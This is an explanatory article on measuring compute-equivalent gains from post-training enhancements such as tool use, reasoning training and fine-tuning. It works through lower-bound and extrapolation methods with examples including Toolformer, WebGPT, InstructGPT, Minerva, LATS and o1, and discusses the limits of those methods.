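# Compute-equivalent gains when an enhanced model scores above every pretrained model

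## What is a compute-equivalent gain, and what goes wrong when no pretrained model reaches the score?

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much a technique improves an AI model. It is the factor by which the developer would have had to increase the computing used in the model's original training to get the same improvement in test scores without the technique. If an ordinary model needs five times as much training to match a model that uses the technique, the gain is 5. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and estimated it for techniques ranging from better prompts to web browsing, using only scores that other researchers had published. Most of their estimates were above 5, and many were above 20.

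Training here means pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage in building a large language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, and a computer slightly adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) after each batch of predictions. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, has 66 billion parameters and was trained on about 280 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4 around 2 × 10^25. The largest runs of 2025 probably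 passed 10^26, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert report.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Scores on most benchmarks rise with training compute, and within a group of similar models they often rise regularly enough that researchers can fit a curve to them. They can then use the curve to convert a difference in score into a difference in training compute.

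Developers and users can also raise a model's score after pretraining, using techniques called post-training enhancements. Davidson and colleagues sort these into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work into steps or pass information between copies of it), methods for choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training. Fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. Since the compute for GPT-4 cost about $50 million, it is useful to know when a cheap technique improves performance as much as a fivefold larger training run would, and to measure the gain.

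The two enhancements that matter most here are tool use and reasoning training. Tool use lets a model call outside software while it answers. Toolformer, an early example, is a model of 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the pretraining compute. Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. It relies largely on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first model of this kind, and reported that its accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent on each question. Letting models use more compute on each answer has since become widespread among developers, according to the *International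 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### The definition

Enhancements are hard to compare because they help with different things. A calculator improves arithmetic and a web browser improves answers to factual questions, but it is unclear whether five points on a mathematics test are a bigger gain than five points on a history test, and some benchmarks do not use percentages. Davidson and colleagues wanted one unit for all enhancements. They chose training compute because scaling research had found a strong relationship between a model's training compute and its general capabilities. Their procedure has four steps.

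1. Train a model with compute C, leave out the enhancement, and measure its performance, p.
2. Apply the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute C, and measure its performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, so that C is the least compute that achieves p. A model that is too large for the amount of text it was trained on wastes compute, and comparing against it inflates the gain. This happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 9 on two sets of mathematics problems using Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. When they repeated the estimate with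 a second group of models that were probably closer to optimal, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, most of them less mathematical. On the eighth, the larger model scored below the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless result.

Step 3 is the difficult one, since steps 1 and 2 are measurements and step 4 is a division. It requires a model family, which is a set of unenhanced models that differ in training compute but share, as nearly as possible, the same design and data. The baseline curve relates compute to score within the family. If f is the function that gives the score on this curve for each amount of compute, then C′ = f⁻¹(p*), and the gain is f⁻¹(p*)/C.

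A gain is therefore always relative to a particular family of models. When the models being compared differ in more than compute, some of the apparent gain may come from the other differences. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 10 for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That estimate is more uncertain because the available comparison was with ChatGPT, which had a different architecture and different training data. They also caution that an enhancement with a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the pretraining, because pretraining tends to help with nearly everything, while an enhancement such as a calculator helps only with some tasks.

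The gain can also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to changes in pretraining and treats the gain as a function of compute, so the usual single number is its value at one point. Its experiments compared the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loose threshold for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The paper also measures the gain in reverse, as how much less compute the new method needs to match a model trained the old way. Davidson and colleagues had already noted that this compute-saving gain is just as valid as their own version. The two agree when the gain is the same at every scale and can differ when it is not.

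### An example with a larger model to compare against

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) describes the enhancement in this example. A language model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a second model called a verifier rates them, and the system submits the solution with the highest rating. Researchers had usually trained verifiers by outcome supervision, which uses only the correctness of the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as good. Under process supervision, people check every step of the training solutions, and the verifier learns to predict their judgment of each step. Labelling 800,000 steps took a lot of work, but the fine-tuning used only about 0.001% as much compute as pretraining.

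Davidson and colleagues use a verifier trained with outcome supervision as their baseline, so their estimate covers only the gain from switching to process supervision, not the gain from having a verifier. The smaller model in the comparison scored 52% with outcome supervision. A larger model, with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute, scored 72% with the same kind of verifier. Process supervision raised the smaller model's score by about 8 points, to 60%.

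What remains is to find how much compute would have taken the baseline from 52% to 60%. Davidson and colleagues assume that the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so that each multiplication of compute by a given factor adds the same number of points. A factor of 200 buys 20 points. Eight points are 8/20 of that distance, so the factor they require is

200^(8/20) = 200^0.4 ≈ 8.

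Each additional point requires about 30% more compute. Eight successive increases of 30% multiply compute by about 8, so C′ is about 8C.

The straight line is drawn through only two points, so we can't tell whether the true curve bends between them. Still, as long as scores rise with compute, a baseline model that scores 60% must use an amount of compute between those of the small and large models, so the gain must lie between 1 and 200. A researcher who doubted the figure of 8 could train a model with eight times the small model's compute and check its score. The enhanced score in this example is in range, meaning that some pretrained model in the family reaches it.

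### When the enhanced model is ahead of them all

Applying process supervision to the larger model instead raises its score from 72% to about 78%. No model in the comparison reaches 78% without process supervision, so the score is out of range. Step 3 still requires the compute of an unenhanced model that scores 78%, but there is no longer a measured point above that score to constrain the curve.

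An enhanced small model will often still score below some existing larger model. But the same enhancement can easily raise one of the best available models to a score that no unenhanced model has reached, and developers want their best models to have the best enhancements.

OpenAI's o1 is an example. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks that GPT-4o is o1's likely predecessor, and that the reasoning models it examined most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. If so, C is close to GPT-4o's compute, and nearly all of the difference in scores comes from reasoning training and the longer answers that go with it. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, helps to show what pretraining alone could achieve by then. OpenAI called it its largest model yet (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). The table gives the percentage of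 questions each model answered correctly on the 2024 AIME (a competition for strong American high-school students), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level), and MATH (competition mathematics problems). The GPT-4o and o1 figures are for a single attempt at each question.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 74.4 |
| GPQA | 50.6 | 71.4 | 77.3 |
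| MATH | 60.3 | no score in the release post | 94.8 |

On AIME, GPT-4.5 scores far above GPT-4o but only half as high as o1. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o1 is smaller on GPQA, about twice the three-point difference between two reported scores for GPT-4o (53.6% in the GPT-4.5 release post and 50.6% in the o1 post). GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o belong to the same family only loosely, since OpenAI credits changes in architecture and optimisation as well as more compute. Even so, when GPT-4.5 came out, neither model had matched o1 on either benchmark without reasoning training. Adding tools widens the gap. In a chart that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models, o3, one of o1's successors, scores 95.2% on the 2024 AIME and the smaller o4-mini scores 98.7%, both with tools.

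On these figures, the answer to "how much more pretraining compute would GPT-4o have needed to match o1?" refers to a model that nobody has trained and that may be impossible to train. Epoch AI points out that when a gain is very large, the pretraining run it implies can be a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there is not enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's. Developers could fill the gap with model-generated text, but that would probably change how scores rise with compute, so the baseline curve would no longer describe the run.

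Researchers can respond in three ways. They can report a lower bound, saying only that the gain exceeds the compute of the largest unenhanced model that o1 beats divided by the compute of o1's base model. They can extrapolate the gain by fitting a curve to the pretrained models they have and extending it up to o1's score, as Epoch AI does with an S-shaped curve. Or they can call the gain undefined, arguing that no amount of pretraining compute corresponds to the score. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this in their formal definition, where a method whose performance levels off would need "infinite" compute to pass certain thresholds.

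## What can be said without extrapolating?

Beating a larger plain model is enough to establish a lower bound on an enhanced model's gain. If a small enhanced model outscores a plain model with 20 times its pretraining compute, and scores rise with compute, the gain is more than 20. Davidson and colleagues turned this argument into a rule, and most of the gains they report are lower bounds derived from it.

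### The lower-bound rule

To apply the rule, a researcher looks for an enhanced model E and a larger model L that lacks the enhancement. Write C for a model's pretraining compute and P for its score. The pair counts if C(L) > C(E) and yet P(E) > P(L). Ideally the two models also belong to the same family. Then

gain > C(L) / C(E).

If the enhanced model falls slightly short of the larger one, Davidson and colleagues use the same ratio as a rough point estimate. If several pairs qualify on one benchmark, they keep the highest ratio, with a few exceptions. For example, when a paper reports several unenhanced baselines, they use the strongest, which lowers the gain.

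Toolformer is the simplest case. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) built it on GPT-J, an open model that took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and compared it with GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much. On MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-J alone got 9.9% right, GPT-3 got 19.8% and Toolformer got 44.0%. Toolformer also beat GPT-3 at filling in missing facts and at questions about dates, so Davidson and colleagues report a gain of more than 20 for all three kinds of task. On question answering, where Toolformer relied mostly on a Wikipedia search engine, it lost to GPT-3 but beat OPT-66B, so the lower bound on the gain is 7. The translation tool brought no significant gain.

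The bound for WebGPT is ten times higher. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The model searches, follows links and quotes passages, then writes an answer from what it has quoted. It writes several answers this way (4 for the smallest model, 64 for the largest), and a second model, trained on human preferences, picks the one to submit. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions, all three WebGPT models answered truthfully more often than any of the GPT-3 models did without the browser. Since the smallest WebGPT beat the largest GPT-3, Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 220. They estimate a gain of about 13 for browsing without the choice among several answers.

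InstructGPT had the highest figure, more than 3,900. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 first on answers written by people, then by reinforcement learning with a reward based on people's rankings of the model's answers. Human judges preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. OpenAI trained all the GPT-3 models on the same 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their sizes, about 130.

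The largest model in this family has only about 130 times the compute of the smallest, so comparing two of them cannot show a gain of 3,900. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance over prompted GPT-3 more than a 30-fold increase in size did, and reinforcement learning improved performance over supervised fine-tuning more than a 130-fold increase did. Davidson and colleagues multiplied 30 by 130 to get 3,900.

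The factor of 130 comes from a direct comparison, in which the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored above the 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning. Multiplying it by 30 to get 3,900 is partly an extrapolation, because it assumes that the fine-tuned model would match a plain GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, thirty times its size, which nobody had. The factor of 30 matches the ratio between the 6-billion and 175-billion-parameter models, so it describes fine-tuning at a much smaller scale. The product is valid only if the gain does not shrink between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

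Davidson and colleagues themselves have doubts about the figure. They call the preference ratings an overly optimistic measure because the reinforcement learning optimised for those ratings. InstructGPT showed little or no gain on many standard language benchmarks. They also suspect that combining several enhancements on one task gives less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured this in pretraining. Multiplying the separate gains of several changes predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

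### Why small starting models give high bounds

The largest plain model in all three comparisons is the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but the size of the smallest enhanced model differs. This matters because no bound can exceed the compute of the largest plain model divided by the compute of the enhanced one. The bound for WebGPT reached 220 partly because Nakano and colleagues included a model with only 760 million parameters. If their smallest model had had 13 billion parameters, the same result would have given a bound of about 13.

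A bound also doesn't reflect how far the enhanced model scores above the pretrained models. Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer with its tools switched off to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. On ASDiv, another set of arithmetic problems, it scored 14.8%, just above GPT-3's 14.0%. With the tools on, it scored 40.4%. The rule gives a gain of "more than 20" in both cases.

An experiment with reasoning models illustrates the ceiling. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, once on ordinary answers and once on answers that include a chain of reasoning. A single larger model wrote both sets of answers to the same prompts, so the sets differ only in format. The table gives average scores on open-ended mathematics problems. The last column applies the lower-bound rule, assuming that Alibaba pretrained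 every size on the same amount of text.

| Parameters | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Largest plain model beaten | Gain is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 0.5 billion | 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 3 billion | 2 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 14 billion | 4.7 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 14 billion | 2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 14 billion | 1 |

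Reasoning adds about 21 points at both 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, more than at 3 billion. The bound still falls from 4.7 to 2 and then to 1, because there are fewer larger plain models to compare against, and none at 14 billion. A developer that adds reasoning to its largest model is in the position shown in the bottom row, and can conclude only that the enhancement helps.

Keeping the highest ratio on each benchmark makes sense if the gain is the same at every size, because the highest of several true lower bounds is then the tightest. If the gain varies, the highest ratio describes the model with the most favourable comparison. For Qwen2.5 the rule would report 4.7, which is the ratio for the 3-billion-parameter model. With noisy scores, picking the maximum also favours lucky results. Davidson and colleagues add that researchers are more likely to include a larger plain model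 in their tests when the comparison makes their method look good.

A high bound can also come from a benchmark on which extra compute does not help. On TruthfulQA, the share of GPT-3's answers that were both truthful and informative did not rise with model size. This makes a bound of 220 easy to get, and a wider range of sizes would probably have raised it. Nakano and colleagues also used human judges to score WebGPT, while they scored GPT-3 with an automated metric.

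Schick and colleagues' test of questions about dates is a more extreme case. Answering requires today's date, which Toolformer could look up in a calendar and the plain models could not. GPT-J scored 3.9%, OPT-66B 1.3% and GPT-3 0.8%. Because plain GPT-J beat GPT-3, which used 20 times as much compute, the rule would assign a gain of more than 20 to an enhancement that did nothing.

Such reversals are fairly common. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that pretrained models often score below others that used less compute, while the best scores after post-training rise much more steadily. A simple check is whether the larger plain model outscores the smaller plain model. GPT-3 passes this check on the arithmetic problems, where it scores about twice as high as GPT-J, so the Toolformer bound is more informative there than on dates. The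 comparison is still between two different model families, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.

### Undertrained comparison models

Even when scores rise with compute, the larger model may have been trained inefficiently. Google trained all its PaLM models on the same 780 billion tokens. That is about 98 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 for the 62-billion one and 1.4 for the 540-billion one, while a common recommendation is 20. Comparison with the largest PaLM inflates the estimated gain of about 9 for chain-of-thought prompting and the gains for Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text.

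We can estimate the size of the bias with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula published in 2022 that Gundlach and colleagues use to study the same problem. It predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69.

The least compute that achieves an error of L is about 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP. PaLM 540B used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but by this formula a well-balanced model could have matched its error with about 7 × 10^23. PaLM 62B used 2.9 × 10^23, and a well-balanced model could have matched its error with about 2.2 × 10^23. The ratio of the two models' compute is therefore about 9 when measured by what they used, and about 3 when measured by what the formula requires for the same errors.

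GPT-3 has the same flaw, with 1.7 tokens per parameter at its largest size. The same calculation cuts the ratio between its 175-billion and 1.3-billion-parameter versions from about 130 to about 50, which lowers the direct bound for InstructGPT by the same factor. These corrections are rough, because the law describes errors in predicting text rather than benchmark scores, and its constants come from other models. The bias can also make the gain look too low, when a small model has wasted compute by being trained on far more text than it needs.

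### Shrinking the enhanced model instead

The compute-saving gain avoids the ceiling by reversing the comparison. The researcher takes the best plain model and looks for the smallest enhanced model that matches it. If f gives the plain score for each amount of compute and g the enhanced score, the two measures are

ordinary gain at C = f⁻¹(g(C)) / C,

compute-saving gain at C = C / g⁻¹(f(C)).

The ordinary gain for the largest model depends on f beyond the last plain model, where there are no data. The compute-saving gain depends on g at smaller sizes. Its target is a score that an existing model has reached, and the enhanced model that matches it is smaller, so a developer can afford to train it. If the smallest enhanced model tested still beats the existing model, as the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did, the result is again only a bound, but the developer can address this by training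 a smaller enhanced model rather than a larger plain one that may be impossible to build.

How far the two measures differ depends on how the benefit changes with size. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a plain model's score, and that the largest plain model has 100 units of compute. Two invented enhancements, A and B, give these scores:

| Units of compute | Plain | With A | With B |
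|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 60 | 75 | 65 |

The largest plain model has 100 units of compute and scores 60. With either enhancement, a model with 10 units also scores 60, so the compute-saving gain is 100/10 = 10 for both. But A raises the largest model's score by 15 points and B raises it by 5. If plain models kept gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the ordinary gain for the largest model would be 10^1.5 ≈ 32 with A and 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 with B. Checking those figures would require plain models with about 3,200 and 320 units of compute, which are larger than any in the family.

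The compute-saving gain of 10 at 100 units is also the ordinary gain at 10 units, where both enhancements are equally good. The saving measured at the top of the range is therefore the ordinary gain of a smaller model, and using it for the largest model requires assuming that the gain stays constant between the two sizes. That is doubtful for tool use, for example. When Schick and colleagues applied their method to smaller models, most of the tools made little difference below about 775 million parameters.

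Researchers sometimes use the same name for both measures. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a compute-equivalent gain of 2 means reaching the same prediction error with half the compute, which is the saving measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* likewise tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability.

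### Small reasoning models against large plain ones

The Qwen2.5 scores are enough to measure the compute-saving gain from reasoning. The plain 14-billion-parameter model scores 53.6. With reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 43.7 and the 3-billion one scores 55.4, so the gain is between 4.7 and 9.3. Linear interpolation between those two scores, with size on a logarithmic scale, puts it at about 5. The same calculation for the plain 3-billion-parameter model gives about 2.4. Both estimates interpolate between existing models. They suggest that the gain grows with size, in which case the ordinary gain for the 14-billion-parameter model would be more than 5, but the experiment has no larger plain model to confirm it.

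These figures count only pretraining compute. Reasoning answers are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary ones, so fine-tuning a reasoning model takes more compute. Boizard and colleagues found that, on open-ended mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning scored about the same as a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and took 1.6 times less compute to fine-tune. That is the relevant comparison for someone who downloads finished base models and pays only for fine-tuning. For a developer that must also pay for pretraining, the smaller model may still be cheaper.

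Something similar has happened among the largest commercial models. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to a September 2025 Epoch AI article listed on the group's *AI software progress* page. On any benchmark where GPT-5 outscores GPT-4.5, the ratio of GPT-4.5's pretraining compute to GPT-5's is a lower bound on the gain from that post-training, provided that the two models are otherwise alike.

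## How is a number produced beyond the range of the data?

The largest compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues report is 1,200,000, but the largest plain model behind it had only about 67 times the compute of the smallest. They reached that figure by fitting a line to the plain models' scores and extending it past the largest model.

### The procedure

The calculation has four steps.

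1. Choose a family of plain models, and collect each one's training compute C and its score P on one benchmark.
2. Fit a curve P = f(C) to these points.
3. Take the enhanced model's score, P*, and find the compute at which the curve reaches it: C′ = f⁻¹(P*).
4. Divide C′ by the pretraining compute of the enhanced model's own base.

Step 3 interpolates if P* lies between two measured scores and extrapolates if P* lies above all of them. The arithmetic is identical, so the two kinds of result look alike. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses the same steps for o1 with an S-shaped curve.

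Step 3 only works if the curve rises with compute. The one meaningless result in Davidson and colleagues' second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting came from a line that sloped downwards. The result was a gain of 0.05, equivalent to shrinking the model twentyfold, even though the prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

Step 1 requires a single model family because newer models tend to beat older ones trained with the same compute. Some of the improvement along a curve drawn through models of different ages therefore comes from better methods rather than more compute.

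### The formula for a straight line

The simplest curve is a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

P = a + b · log₁₀ C.

Here b is the number of points that the score rises for each tenfold increase in compute. Solving for the compute that gives the enhanced score P* yields

C′ = 10^((P* − a)/b).

If the base model lies on the line, its compute is C = 10^((P − a)/b), where P is its score without the enhancement. Dividing one by the other removes a, and leaves

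gain = 10^(d/b), where d = P* − P.

The earlier estimate of 8 for process supervision is a case of this formula, with b ≈ 8.7 and d = 8.

The gain is 10 raised to the power of the rise in score divided by the slope of the line, where the slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. For Google's PaLM models, the slope was about 29 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and only about 4 on the harder MATH problems. Ten extra points are therefore worth 2.2 times the compute on GSM8K and about 320 times on MATH. The lines for later models are steeper on hard benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* puts the slope at around 12 points on the Diamond subset of GPQA, for models above 10^24 FLOP, and around 17 on MATH Level 5, the hardest of the MATH problems. On those slopes, which come from models of many families, ten points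 would be worth about 7 and 4 times the compute.

### Minerva

The figure of 1,200,000 is for Minerva, introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took three pretrained PaLM models and continued training them on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, along with some ordinary text. Their cleaning procedure kept many symbols that standard cleaning removes from such pages. They also tested majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions to a problem and submits the most common final answer. The smallest Minerva model wrote 256 solutions to each MATH problem.

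The table gives the percentage of problems solved. OCWCourses is a set of 272 undergraduate science problems from MIT courses, and MMLU-STEM is a set of multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics. The compute figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 3.74 × 10^22 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 22.0 |
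| PaLM 62B | 2.90 × 10^23 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 33.0 | 39.1 |
| PaLM 540B | 2.53 × 10^24 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
| Minerva 8B | 3.74 × 10^22 | 14.1 | 7.7 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Minerva 8B with voting | 3.74 × 10^22 | 25.4 | 12.5 | 28.4 | 43.4 |

Minerva 8B outscores PaLM 540B on MATH, so the lower-bound rule gives a gain of more than 67, the ratio of the two models' sizes. Voting raises Minerva's score by another 11 points, but the bound stays at 67 because there is no larger PaLM to compare it with. The bound is also 67 on OCWCourses, but Minerva's lead over PaLM 540B is about two questions.

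To go further, we need the line. A least-squares fit to the three PaLM scores on MATH gives

P = 4.9 + 4.0 × (log₁₀ C − 23.48).

Setting P to 14.1 gives log₁₀ C′ = 23.48 + 9.2/4.0 = 25.78, or about 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing by PaLM 8B's 3.74 × 10^22 FLOP gives a gain of about 1,600. With voting, P is 25.4, log₁₀ C′ is 28.61, and the gain is about 1.1 million. Davidson and colleagues report gains of 1,700 without voting and 1,200,000 with it.

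The short formula gives a slightly different answer. The rise from 1.5 to 14.1 is 12.6 points, and 10^(12.6/4.0) is about 1,400. The answers differ because PaLM 8B scores 0.2 points above the fitted line, and on a slope this shallow 0.2 points correspond to a difference of more than 10% in compute. Voting contributes 11.3 points, which multiplies the gain by nearly 700.

The published figures are easier to judge when converted to training runs. A model with 1,700 times the compute of PaLM 8B would take 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 25 times as much as PaLM 540B and around three times the estimate for GPT-4. The voting figure, 1,200,000 times the compute of PaLM 8B, would take 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 18,000 times as much as PaLM 540B. That is some 90 times the compute of the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI.

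Such a line quickly gives implausibly large gains for the larger Minerva models. Minerva 540B scored 33.6% on MATH, which the line converts into a gain of about 1.8 million. With voting it scored 50.3%, which converts into a gain of nearly 30 billion.

### What flattens the line

Davidson and colleagues comment that some of these estimates "seem implausibly high" and suggest that a straight line does not capture how scores rise. PaLM's scores on MATH are all below 9%, and accuracy can be a poor guide to progress that close to zero. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* examines six tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance. On all six, the models' predictions moved closer to the right answers as compute grew, even while accuracy stayed flat. If something similar happened on MATH, the three PaLM scores understate how much a larger model would have gained from each further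 tenfold increase in compute.

PaLM 540B's undertraining also flattens the line, because the wasted compute moves the model to the right without raising its score. If we replace the compute used by PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B with the amounts the Chinchilla formula requires to reach the same errors, the slope on MATH rises from 4.0 to about 5.6. The gain from fine-tuning then falls from 1,600 to about 200, and the gain with voting falls from 1.1 million to about 20,000.

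This rough correction changes the compute of the two models by less than a factor of four, but it changes the final answer by a factor of about fifty.

The compute used for the extra training matters much less. Minerva 8B was trained on 164 billion tokens after pretraining, about a fifth of the 780 billion used to pretrain PaLM. Adding this compute to the total in step 4 would lower the gain from 1,600 to about 1,300.

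### The same method inside the range

On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, Minerva 8B scores below PaLM 540B, so the line only has to interpolate between measured points. The table compares the gains from a least-squares line with those that Davidson and colleagues published.

| Benchmark | Points per tenfold compute | Gain from fine-tuning | Published | Gain with voting | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
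| MATH | 4.0 | 1,600 | 1,700 | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 3.0 | 71 | 67 | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 28.6 | 2.4 | 5 | 6.4 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 20.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 12 | 12 |

The published gains on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM run from 5 to 12. The gain for fine-tuning alone on GSM8K is hard to reproduce. The line gives 2.4 for Minerva 8B and would give 5.7 for Minerva 62B.

Larger PaLM models put upper limits on the gains for GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, which limits how wrong those estimates can be. Minerva 8B with voting scores 28.4% on GSM8K, less than PaLM 62B, which had 7.8 times the compute. As long as scores rise with compute, the gain must be below 7.8 whatever the shape of the curve. On MMLU-STEM, Minerva with voting scores between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B, so the gain is between 7.8 and 68, and the estimate of 12 is off by a factor of six at most. On MATH, the gain has a lower limit of 67 but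 no upper limit.

Fine-tuning and voting together raised Minerva 8B's score by 24 points on both MATH and GSM8K, and by 21 on MMLU-STEM, so they were not obviously more useful on MATH. But the slopes differ, since PaLM models gained seven times as many points on GSM8K as on MATH from each tenfold increase in compute.

### Three scales and a good fit

Davidson and colleagues allow this method only when researchers have tested the plain models at three or more scales and either a straight line against log compute or a power law fits the scores well. A line passes exactly through any two points, so at least three scores are needed to test the fit.

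Minerva meets both requirements. The fitted line on MATH misses each of the three PaLM scores by less than half a point. But the rule sets no limit on how far anyone may extend a line that fits. The PaLM models span 1.8 factors of ten in compute. The estimate for fine-tuning goes 1.4 factors of ten past the largest of them, and the estimate with voting goes 4.2 past it, more than twice the span of the data. Davidson and colleagues add that benchmark scores often level off or fall with scale, and that readers should take estimates from simple curves "with a grain of salt". They did not work out the true curve for any benchmark.

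The paper's summary table leaves out some of this caution. It lists the gain from fine-tuning and voting as more than 2,000 on the two mathematics benchmarks. A reader would take "more than" to mean a lower bound from a larger model, but the PaLM models support only "more than 67", and the higher figure depends on extending the fitted line.

### A line through two points

Davidson and colleagues do not always use three scales. They drew lines through two points for process supervision, chain-of-thought prompting, and an agent called LATS, whose score lies far above both of its points. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) built LATS on GPT-3.5 in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*. An ordinary agent follows one chain of thoughts and actions, such as looking something up, until it gives an answer. LATS explores a branching tree of possible steps,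 rates them, returns to the promising ones, and writes notes on its failures before trying again.

Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. With GPT-3.5, a simpler agent method called ReAct answered 32% correctly, and the best version of LATS answered 71%, which is 39 points higher. To convert this into compute, Davidson and colleagues used scores from *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4 scored about 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with plain prompting. They assumed that GPT-4 had ten times the training compute, so b, the number of points added by a tenfold increase in compute, is 15 and the gain is 10^(39/15) ≈ 400. They call the estimate very uncertain because they had only two data points.

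Chen and colleagues also report scores for two other ways of prompting the same models, and each gives a different slope. The last column shows the compute-equivalent gain for the 39 points at each slope.

| Prompting method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Difference | Gain for 39 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 22.4 | 37.2 | 14.8 | 430 |
| Chain of thought | 28.0 | 45.0 | 17.0 | 200 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 42.0 | 10.6 | 4,800 |

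Davidson and colleagues measured the rise from a ReAct score but took the slope from plain-prompting scores. Using ReAct for both would have been more consistent and given an estimate of 4,800.

The tenfold ratio is also a guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed the compute of either model. For a line through two points, the gain is the compute ratio raised to the power d/s, where d is the score improvement from the enhancement and s is the difference between the two models' scores. Here that power is 2.6. If GPT-4 used five times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the gain would be about 66, and if it used twenty times as much, about 2,400.

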